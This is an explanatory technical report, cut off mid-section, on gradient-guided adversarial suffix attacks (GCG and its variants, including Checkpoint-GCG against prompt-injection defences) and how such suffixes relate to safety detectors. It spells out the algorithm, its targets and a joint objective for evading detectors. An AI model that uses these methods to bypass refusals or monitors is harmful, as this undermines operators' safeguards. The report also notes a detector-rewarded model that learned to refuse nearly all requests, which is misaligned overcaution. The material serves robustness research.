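# Gradient-guided suffix attacks and their limits against classifier-based defences

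## Chat models, safety detectors and adversarial suffixes

A chat model here is a language model that answers users and that its developers have trained to refuse some requests. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of an otherwise unchanged request so that the model will answer it instead of refusing. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to choose token swaps that make the opening of a compliant answer more likely.

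Many AI services supplement the chat model's own refusals with a detector, a separate classifier that scores the prompt or the answer as harmful or harmless. GCG's usual objective does not include that score. Attackers and defenders therefore need to know whether a suffix that makes the chat model comply will also fool a detector that receives the same text.

### Tokens, probabilities and logits

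A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The system picks the next token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

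Suppose, for illustration, that the vocabulary held only three tokens and that a harmful request produced these logits for the first token of the reply:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 4 | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| Sure | 2 | 0.114 | −2.17 |
| The | 1 | 0.042 | −3.17 |

The model would most likely open with an apology, but every earlier token can shift the logits. If text added to the end of the prompt raised the logit of "Sure" from 2 to 4, its probability would rise from 11% to 49%.

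The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If the two tokens after "Sure" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the three-token string has a probability of about 0.046 and a log-probability of about −3.1.

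Analysing a classifier usually requires a related quantity, the log-odds. For an event with probability *p*, the log-odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The sigmoid function converts log-odds back to a probability. When two tokens compete, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference between their logits, which is 2 for "Sorry" against "Sure" in the table. Log-odds also make changes near 0% and 100% easier to see. A move from 99% to 99.9% is small as a probability but adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

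### Refusal training and separate detectors

Developers first pre-train a chat model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024, *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*). The model learns to decline harmful requests during the later stages. It generates refusals from the same next-token probabilities as any other reply, not through a separate refusal module.

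A chat model's refusal can be measured before it writes a word. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) added up the softmax probabilities of eight typical refusal openers at the first reply token. Refusal is also fragile. The same study tested 15 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or put in a jailbreak-style wrapper. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

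Unlike a chat model, a safety detector is trained to label text. It outputs a score or verdict that another part of the service acts on. It can flag a request that the chat model would answer, or pass one that the chat model would refuse.

The two safeguards can still be linked through training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes using a detector's verdicts as the reward when training a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, to be safer. Rewarding safe verdicts alone taught the chat model to refuse nearly everything, and its refusal rate in non-reasoning mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the rate down to 5.3%, while the share of replies that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. A chat model trained this way has learned some of the detector's judgments, but it is still a separate network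 with its own weights, so the two need not fail on the same inputs.

### Where a detector sits

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which judges the request alone, from response moderation, which judges the chat model's answer given the request. A service can moderate the prompt before the chat model runs, the response afterwards, or both. The Qwen Team attributes some of the disagreement between benchmarks to this choice. Some benchmarks allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others block them.

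Detectors can also run while the chat model is still writing. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores the prompt and then each token of the reply as it appears, and flags the reply once two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced a pair of input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then evaluates the growing answer together with the prompt. Their reason was that some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

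A suffix's effect on a detector depends on where the detector is placed. A detector on the prompt receives the suffix directly, so the added tokens can push its score up or down. A detector that receives only the answer never processes the suffix, so the attacker can influence it only through what the chat model writes. If the suffix succeeds in producing a plainly harmful answer, that answer is what the detector is designed to flag. An exchange classifier receives both the prompt, including the suffix, and the answer.

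### Three ways to build a detector

The smallest detectors in common use are encoders with a classification head. An encoder is a language network that turns a whole text into vectors of numbers instead of continuing it, and the head is a small layer that maps those vectors to a logit for each class. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) traces the development of these detectors from classifiers based on BERT, an early encoder, to newer ones based on ModernBERT. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) gives the example of Prompt Guard 2, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, and describes such models as efficient but typically narrow in scope.

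A guard model, by contrast, is a full language model that gives its verdict as a token. The generative version of Qwen3Guard, for example, comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen Team trained it on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. The service gives it a written instruction containing the task, the safety policy, the harm categories and the conversation to judge. The model then writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", followed by a harm category. The "controversial" label covers text on which reasonable policies differ. To find such text, the team trained stricter and looser versions of the model and marked the samples on which these versions disagreed.

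Because the verdict is a token, it has a probability, which a researcher with access to the model can use to get a continuous score rather than a yes-or-no answer. Mishra and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama Guard 3 by subtracting the log-probability of "safe" from that of "unsafe" at the position of the verdict. Such a guard model works the same way as a chat model but is used for a different task. Not every guard model works this way. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard uses classification heads on the network's final layer instead of writing a verdict.

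Other detectors work on a chat model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe as a small classifier trained on these activations. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the text, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid function. Probes need little extra computation because the chat model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Unlike the other designs, a probe takes its input from the same computation that an adversarial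 suffix is meant to disturb.

### Thresholds and errors

The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags any text that scores above it. A false positive is a harmless text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it passes. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Since almost all traffic is harmless, operators tend to fix the false positive rate first. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each detector to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to 0.1% on the same kind of data, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Out of a million harmless prompts, a 1% rate would wrongly flag 10,000 and a 0.05% rate would flag 500. A suffix that evades a detector set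 to 0.05% might well be caught at 1%, so an evasion result means little unless the detector's threshold is known.

The right setting also depends on whose definition of harm applies. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, where 100 is best) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode does better, with 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode.

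A detector can rank texts well and still miss most of the harmful ones at its threshold. When Karne rewrote harmful requests in indirect language, Qwen3Guard scored a random rewritten request above a random harmless prompt 85% of the time, but at the 1% setting it flagged 40% of the rewritten requests.

Real systems also combine scores, so an attacker who lowers one score may still fail against the combination. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe classifies the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Anthropic's system escalates suspicious exchanges to a second classifier and takes a weighted average of the two logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

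### What the attacker can see

An attacker searching for a suffix needs feedback, and the kind available depends on their access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradients that GCG requires. With score access, the attacker gets only numbers, such as a probability of harm for each text submitted. With label-only access, the attacker sees only whether the text was flagged or passed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise treats white-box and black-box evasion separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

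The boundaries between these levels of access are not firm. Verma and colleagues point out that a setting in some programming interfaces, meant for adjusting the logits of chosen tokens, can reveal token-level probabilities, so an attacker can get scores from a closed model. An attacker may also have different access to a service's chat model and its detector. The Qwen Team has released every Qwen3Guard model under an open licence, so an attacker could have white-box access to the detector of a service whose chat model is closed. More often, perhaps, the attacker has an open chat model to practise on and sees only the detector's verdicts.

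In that situation the attacker depends on transfer, which means that a suffix works on a model it was not optimised against. A suffix transfers between chat models if both give the harmful answer, but to transfer from a chat model to a detector, a suffix built to change an answer would also have to change a classification.

### Counting successes

Two easily confused rates measure how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, which usually means that the chat model gives a harmful answer. The evasion rate, which concerns only the detector, is the share of texts flagged without the attack that pass with it.

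Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 harmful requests. After an attacker adds a suffix to each request, the chat model answers 60 of the 100, and the detector passes 20 of the 80 it flagged before, along with the 20 it never flagged. The attack success rate against the chat model is 60% and the evasion rate is 25%. These two rates don't determine how many requests get through the whole service. The number could be anywhere from 0, if the chat model refuses every request that the detector passes, to 40, if it answers all of them.

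The definition of success needs just as much care. Many studies count a reply as an answer if it contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. Mishra and colleagues had 135 such replies to harmful prompts audited, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised, or refused in words not on the list. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test. They grade each response against a rubric and count it as harmful only if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. In their tests on stored jailbreaks, the attack also fails if the classifier flags the exchange at any point.

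### Whether compliance predicts a missed detection

Some evidence suggests that chat models and detectors fail on the same requests. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. The chat model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Detectors also did worse on the indirect versions. Among these, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that the chat model refused and only 4% of those it answered, while Qwen3Guard caught 55% and 26%. According to Karne, both systems treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so indirect wording misleads both.

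That explanation does not obviously apply to suffixes. A suffix leaves the blunt request unchanged and adds text after it, so whatever made the request look harmful to a detector is still there.

Mishra and colleagues offer a useful way to think about the difference. They model a detector's score as a mixture of a judgment about the request and the chat model's own plan to refuse. For probes, the mixture depends on where in the text they take the activations. Just before the reply begins, the score of Latent Guard, one such activation-based detector, largely follows the chat model's decision. At the end of the user's instruction it mostly does not. A suffix that removes the plan to refuse should therefore drag down a score taken just before the reply. (The earlier position is no safe haven, since the last token of the instruction would then belong to the suffix.)

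A separate guard model has no access to how the chat model is going to respond, but in the same study Llama Guard 3's scores correlated with the chat models' refusals, even after the researchers controlled for harm and for how often other models refused the same prompt. This is probably because the features that make a request look harmful also make chat models refuse it. But the correlation was measured on ordinary and reworded requests, and neither Karne nor Mishra and colleagues tested optimised suffixes. A search that optimises strongly for the chat model's reply, without also optimising for the detector's score, could break the correlation.

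## How greedy coordinate-gradient search builds a suffix

GCG grew out of a method for fooling text classifiers, which used gradients to choose tokens that would change a text's label. Researchers later adapted the method to find prompts that would draw knowledge out of a language model, and in 2023 to make chat models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. The way of choosing tokens stayed much the same, but each version optimised a different quantity.

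### From text classifiers to prompts

Gradient methods suit images because an attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because an attacker can only replace a character or token with another whole one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by representing each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, in which the entry for the character present is 1 and all the others are 0. Swapping *a* for *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. The attacker predicts how much the swap will change the classifier's loss by subtracting the gradient entry for *a* from the gradient entry for *b*.

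One forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier give this estimate for every possible swap in the text, whereas testing the swaps directly would take a forward pass for each. Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for swaps that raised a news classifier's loss on the correct label. They made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" changed a story's label from world news to science and technology.

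Whole-word swaps were harder because the researchers wanted the sentence to keep its meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer hasn't been fooled. When replacements had to have a similar meaning and be the same part of speech, swapping one or two words fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. GCG has no such requirement because its suffix comes after the request and can be gibberish, so the search has many more options.

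Later work added tokens instead of editing the text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes gradient searches for short token sequences that work when attached to any input. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this kind of search to study what a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanks, had picked up in training. They placed a few trigger tokens between the input and a blank, and searched for triggers that made the right label word likely in the blank. With these triggers, the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of 91.4% of film reviews correctly without fine-tuning, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they wrote by hand.

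HotFlip relied on the gradient's estimates to choose replacement tokens, but AutoPrompt uses them only to make a shortlist. It picks one trigger position, takes the *k* tokens with the best estimates there, runs the model on each of the *k* resulting prompts and keeps the prompt that gives the target output the highest probability.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They noted that earlier automatic searches had failed to break chat models reliably, even with full access to the weights, and described their own algorithm as a simple extension of AutoPrompt.

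### The target string and the loss

The attacker wants a harmful answer. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formulates this as a search for any suffix that makes a judge return the verdict 1 on the model's reply. Because the verdict is always 0 or 1, it has no slope for a gradient search to follow. GCG therefore uses a substitute, the probability that the reply opens with a chosen target string.

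Let *x* be the full prompt, including the system prompt, the request and the suffix, and let *y*₁ to *y*ₕ be the tokens of the target string. The likelihood objective is

*L*(*x*) = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₕ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₕ₋₁)]

The loss is the string's log-probability with the sign reversed, so the three-token opening in the previous section has a loss of about 3.1. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to begin with the target.

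The attacker can compute this loss without having the chat model generate any text. They place the target string after the prompt, and one forward pass gives the probability of every target token.

Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening as the target, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply will probably carry on, because the text it is continuing already contains an agreement. They also considered using a complete harmful answer but decided against it for two reasons. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be less likely than others. A complete answer also fits only one request, while they wanted a suffix that would work on many.

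A target can also be too short. If the attacker aimed only for the word "Sure", the search might produce an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. "Sure" would then be very likely, but the attack would fail. Restating the request in the target ties the agreement to the harmful task.

### One step of the search

The search starts from a placeholder, usually a row of exclamation marks, and leaves everything outside the suffix unchanged. Each step then runs as follows:

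1. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. This gives an estimate, as in HotFlip, of what every token in the vocabulary would do to the loss at that position.
2. For each position, it shortlists the *k* tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are the tokens with the largest predicted falls in the loss.
3. It draws a batch of *B* single swaps. For each one it picks a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist, and leaves the rest of the suffix as it was.
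4. It runs the chat model on each of the *B* modified prompts and computes the exact loss.
5. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and begins the next step from there.

The search is greedy because it takes the best immediate swap without looking ahead, and each position in the suffix is a coordinate. As published, the algorithm compares the candidates only with one another and not with the suffix they came from, so the loss goes up if every candidate is worse than that suffix. When attacking several models at once, Zou and colleagues therefore kept the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run.

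A toy example shows why the fourth step is needed. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the suffix is a single token, currently A. The model represents each token by one number, *z*, and the loss is 3 − 2*z* + *z*². At A, *z* is 0 and the slope of the loss is −2, so each token's gradient entry is −2 times its value of *z*.

| Token | *z* | Gradient entry | Predicted loss | True loss | Probability of target |
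|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5.0% |
| B | 3 | −6 | −3 | 6 | 0.25% |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 13.5% |
| D | −1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.25% |

The gradient ranks B first by a wide margin, with a predicted loss of −3. That value is impossible because a negative log-probability cannot fall below zero. The gradient extends a straight line from A, but the true loss curves upwards well before B. If the search accepted the top-ranked token without evaluating it, the probability of the target would drop from 5% to 0.25%. With a shortlist of two, the search evaluates both B and C, finds that B has a loss of 6 and C a loss of 2, and moves to C.

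The gradient only has to be good enough to get a useful token onto the shortlist, so *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient with an estimate. A small learned predictor makes this estimate from the model's internal activations in the forward pass, which removes the need for a backward pass. The loss and the exact evaluation stay the same. The saving should matter most when batches are small, since with large ones the forward passes account for nearly all of the computation.

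### What a run costs

In their comparison of methods, Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, a batch of 512 candidates, and 500 steps. One suffix therefore takes 512 × 500 = 256,000 exact evaluations, plus one gradient computation per step.

The shortlists together hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tries at most a tenth of them. Using the gradient to narrow the choice to these shortlists saves a great deal of work. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single swaps, and evaluating them all for one step would take two and a half times as many forward passes as the entire 500-step run.

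With the same batch size, AutoPrompt uses all of its evaluations on one position per step, while GCG spreads them over the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change had a surprisingly large effect. They did not establish why, but a likely reason is that AutoPrompt often picks a position where no available swap helps much and then has to make one anyway.

### One suffix for many requests and models

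An attacker who builds a suffix for one request at a time needs a full run for each. A universal suffix, which works on many requests, takes one longer run. To find one, Zou and colleagues used the same suffix for every training request but gave each request its own target string, since each target restates its request. The algorithm adds up the gradients from the different requests to make the shortlists, and adds up the losses to choose the winning swap. It clips each gradient to a length of one before adding them, which limits how far a single request can dominate the sum.

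The search starts with the first request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the requests included so far. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for the full set from the start.

The algorithm can also take the same sums over several chat models. If the models share a tokenizer, the tool that splits text into tokens, their gradients have one entry for each token in the same vocabulary, so the algorithm can add them directly. Zou and colleagues combined two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs, and added two sizes of another open model, Guanaco, in another run. Some of the resulting suffixes also worked on chat models not used in the search.

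Each training request added to the search increases the number of evaluations at each step. Once all 25 are included, a batch of 512 candidates takes 12,800 evaluations, and twice as many with two models.

### White-box results from 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to output a given harmful string exactly. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and the adversarial tokens made up the whole user prompt. In the second, the attack added a suffix to a harmful request and succeeded if the model made any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, with a human judging where necessary. The table gives the attack success rates for AutoPrompt and GCG on the two models that the searches had direct access to.

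| Task | Chat model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, 100 held-out requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, 100 held-out requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

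The exact-string results give the cleanest comparison of AutoPrompt and GCG, because an attack succeeds only if the model produces the target string, which can be checked without judgment. Two other gradient-based methods, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the strings on either model. On harmful requests, AutoPrompt and GCG both succeeded so often against Vicuna that the results barely distinguish them, so Llama-2 is the more useful test.

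The last two Llama-2 rows show an odd result. Suffixes made for a single request succeeded 56% of the time, while one suffix made for 25 requests succeeded on 84% of held-out requests. The two sets of test requests were different, but a universal suffix can also serve as a suffix for an individual request, so many of the failed individual searches probably missed a suffix that would have worked. Requiring success on several requests may have kept the universal search from getting stuck.

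These models are now three years old, and the rates belong to them. Later work has mostly asked how good the search itself is.

### The gap between gradients and real swaps

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, traced much of GCG's inefficiency to the error in the toy example. The gradient is computed as if the one-hot vector could change continuously, but a real swap changes it in one discrete step. They point out that if the gradient accurately predicted the effects of swaps, a shortlist of one token would be enough and the large batch would be unnecessary.

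Li and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the chat model. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, is a stack of blocks, each of which computes an update and adds it to its own input. Information can therefore pass through the update or bypass it along a skip connection. They measured the gradients along both routes during GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that in most blocks the two pointed in opposing directions and partly cancelled out.

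To compare the two routes, the researchers changed a token at random, recorded the model's internal state on each route, and then inserted the changed state into only one route of the original computation. Changes on the skip connection affected the loss far more. They then halved the gradient from the updates at every block and otherwise ran GCG as usual. On 100 AdvBench requests, the share of suffixes that made the model output the exact target string rose from 54% to 72%. The attack success rate, as judged by the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, rose from 38% to 62%. When they reduced the gradient from the skip connections instead, both rates fell to zero.

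Together with a second technique borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, the change brought exact matches to 87% and attack success to 68%, at little extra computing cost. (Searches that use no gradients at all can also match GCG, which fits the picture of the gradient as a rough guide.)

The two rates also show that a suffix can succeed on the likelihood objective and still fail as an attack. With ordinary GCG, 54% of the suffixes produced the target string, but only 38% produced an answer that the classifier judged harmful. At least 16% of the suffixes therefore produced the target string without producing an answer judged harmful. The improved search raised both rates, but at least 19% of its suffixes still failed in this way.

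How success was judged probably also explains part of the large disagreement with the 2023 results. Li and colleagues measured a 26.7% success rate for GCG's universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 84% in the original study. Their own method reached 60.3%. The original study counted any reasonable attempt at the task as a success. Different random starting conditions could also matter, because the result depends so much on a single suffix.

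### Other changes to the search

Researchers have since altered almost every part of GCG, and *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) briefly surveys these changes. I-GCG uses different target templates and starting suffixes and changes how the search updates the tokens. AmpleGCG trains a model on successful suffixes to generate new ones without a fresh search. DSN adds a term to the loss that makes refusals less likely, and GJO loosens the requirement that the reply follow a set pattern. *Breadth Beats Depth* itself proposes keeping the individual steps unchanged but replacing one long run with several short ones, then choosing which of the resulting suffixes to develop further.

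Other work questions whether the adversarial tokens need to form a suffix. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) treats their position as a choice that earlier studies neglected, and compares placing them before and after the request. *SlotGCG* (2026) allows them anywhere inside the request. The algorithm inserts a probe token into every gap in the request, then selects gaps for the adversarial tokens and fills them by ordinary GCG search.

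All of these variants still optimise the chat model's reply. The changes described here make the search faster or more reliable, or give it a better target, but none of them uses a detector's score.

### A re-test with stricter judging

In 2025, Tan, Li and colleagues re-tested GCG in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, using two models much smaller than those of 2023 and one larger. They ran each attack ten times with different random seeds. They did the usual check for stock refusal phrases in the replies, and also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each reply was harmful or broke policy.

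| Chat model | AdvBench, phrase check | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the phrase check overstated the attack's success rate by about 30 percentage points on both of the smaller models. The audit by Mishra and colleagues also suggested that the check overstates success. The check failed completely on GPT-OSS-20B, because the model writes out its thinking and rarely uses the listed phrases in it.

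Tan and colleagues also tried T-GCG, a version of the search that sometimes accepts a slightly worse swap to try to escape a dead end. On Llama-3.2-1B, its best setting raised the success rate measured by phrase check from 68.7% to 73.6%. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the difference was within the margin of error, so the improvement may not be real.

They conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that these models' more complex loss surfaces make good suffixes harder to find. The experiment can't establish this. The three models come from three developers with different training methods, so size is only one of many differences between them. The search budget was also small. Each run used 200 steps with a batch of 100, or 20,000 evaluations, compared with the original 256,000. A search cut short will do worst on the models where suffixes are hardest to find.

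With GPT-4o as the judge, all three models were more vulnerable to coding requests, which GPT-4o also wrote for the study, than to AdvBench requests. The difference was more than 23 points on Llama-3.2-1B. Tan and colleagues suggest that harm is harder for a model to recognise in a request for code. If so, a model's attack success rate depends heavily on what the attacker asks for.

### Models that reason before answering

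Another difference that matters to GCG is that GPT-OSS-20B, unlike the two smaller models, reasons before it answers. An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the prompt, and the search places the target string there. A reasoning model first writes its reasoning between two markers, then gives its final answer.

The attacker now has to decide where to put the target. The obvious place is the start of the final answer, but the target's probability there depends on the preceding reasoning, which changes with the suffix. Scoring one candidate exactly would require generating the model's reasoning, often hundreds of tokens, before computing the loss. Doing this for 512 candidates per step takes a lot of compute. The attacker could instead hold one reasoning passage fixed, but the model might never write that passage in response to the finished suffix.

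Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, judged it infeasible to place the target in the final answer because of the compute required and the size of the search space. They placed it immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, so that the model would begin a harmful answer instead of reasoning. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about the safety of requests, and compared it with a version that had learned to reason only by imitating written examples.

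The attack often disrupted the format without getting a harmful answer. In 31% of its replies, the model trained by reinforcement learning never produced the marker that closes the reasoning. This almost never happened under PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues describe three patterns. Sometimes the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, closed the reasoning and then gave a safe answer. Sometimes it began with the compliant opening but immediately refused. In other cases, its reasoning never ended and never mentioned the harmful content.

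When the closing marker was present, the model avoided a harmful answer 93% of the time, compared with 83% for the version trained by imitation. Without the marker, the rates were 84% and 79%.

These figures depend on what counts as an answer. Kim and colleagues judged only the text after the closing marker where there was one, so a harmful passage in the reasoning followed by a safe answer counted as a successful defence. That makes sense if users never see the reasoning, but in a service that displays it, they would see the harmful passage.

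The results also don't show that reasoning protects against gradient search in general. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a bigger budget or a better target string would make the attack stronger. They suggest targeting the beginning of a reasoning passage that leads towards a harmful answer, instead of the answer itself. This target would still take little compute to evaluate, because it would come right after the opening marker, and it would not force the model out of its normal format.

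### When the search fails but a suffix exists

A low success rate can mean that few working suffixes exist, or that the search did not find them. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, found a way to tell these apart. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material a model processes, such as an email it is summarising. Developers can fine-tune a model to ignore such instructions, and GCG had low reported success rates against two defences that do this, StruQ and SecAlign.

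Yang and colleagues hid an instruction to print one particular word and used GCG to search for a suffix that would make the model obey. They counted an attack as successful if the reply began with that word. Ordinary GCG, run for the standard 500 steps, succeeded 6% of the time against Llama-3-8B with the SecAlign defence.

Checkpoint-GCG changes only where the search begins. Fine-tuning gradually moves a model's weights from the undefended version to the defended one, and developers can save copies, or checkpoints, along the way. The search first attacks an early checkpoint, which is still easy to break. It then uses the resulting suffix as the starting point for the next checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. Because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, a suffix that works on one should need only small changes to work on the next.

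Across three chat models, with 50 test cases for each, Checkpoint-GCG raised success rates to up to 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Extra computing time does not explain the difference, because ordinary GCG improved only marginally when Yang and colleagues gave it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used in total. On a second dataset with 20 different hidden instructions, ordinary GCG with the larger budget reached 15% on the defended Llama model, while Checkpoint-GCG reached 80%. For universal suffixes on the same model, ordinary GCG reached 0% on held-out prompts and Checkpoint-GCG reached 75%.

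So the suffixes existed, and a search using the same moves and loss could find them from a better starting point. Evaluators who ran only ordinary GCG would have mistaken the difficulty of the search for the strength of the defence.

Outside attackers normally lack a developer's checkpoints but may not need them. If both the original and the defended weights are public, an attacker can blend them in varying proportions to make substitute checkpoints. With 51 such blends, Yang and colleagues succeeded on 90% of 20 test cases, in an average of about 1,200 steps. They also attacked a separately released defended model, Meta-SecAlign-8B, starting from a universal suffix that Checkpoint-GCG had found on a related model. After five more steps, the search produced a suffix that worked on 78% of held-out prompts. When the search started from a suffix that ordinary GCG had found on the related model,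 it was still at 0% after 5,000 steps.

This kind of search is well suited to prompt injection with a one-word target, because the attacker only needs the model to print that word. With a harmful request, a better starting point would make the target string easier to reach, but the model could still open with that string and then give no harmful help. Li and colleagues found that this happened in at least 16% of the ordinary GCG attempts they measured.

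## What the likelihood objective rewards and what a detector scores

GCG's loss depends only on the probability that the chat model opens its reply with the target string, so some suffixes reach a low loss without drawing a harmful answer. A detector's verdict is even less closely tied to the loss, because a different network computes it.

### The two objectives

Let *s* be the suffix, *p* a probability under the chat model and *q* a probability under a detector that receives the prompt. An attacker who wants the chat model to comply minimises the likelihood objective:

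*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(target string | request, *s*)

An attacker who wants the detector to pass the prompt minimises the detector objective, which is the log-odds of the harmful class:

*D*(*s*) = log *q*(harmful | request, *s*) − log *q*(harmless | request, *s*)

Researchers who attack detectors directly use objectives of this second form. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, attacked a classifier that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a chat model's reply is harmful, and minimised the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, attacked models that detect security flaws in code, and maximised the log-probability of the label "BENIGN" minus that of "VULNERABLE". Both studies used GCG's search but changed its objective.

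*L* does not include the detector's probability *q*. If an attacker runs GCG twice against the same chat model with the same random seed, and the service replaces its detector between runs, both runs will produce the same suffix. Any change in a detector's score is therefore a by-product of the search.

GCG can still change the detector's score *D* substantially as a by-product, because *D* also depends on the suffix. Each swap that GCG accepts may raise or lower *D*, but *D* doesn't affect which swaps it accepts. An attacker who needs both to raise the target's likelihood and to evade the detector can put both terms into one joint objective, which is a different attack.

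### A large gain and a small by-product

Suppose a suffix raises the probability of the target string from one in a million to 0.6 and also slightly lowers a detector's score.

| | Request alone | Request with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target string | 0.000001 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood objective *L* | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Detector objective *D* (log-odds) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Detector's probability of harm | 0.98 | 0.96 |

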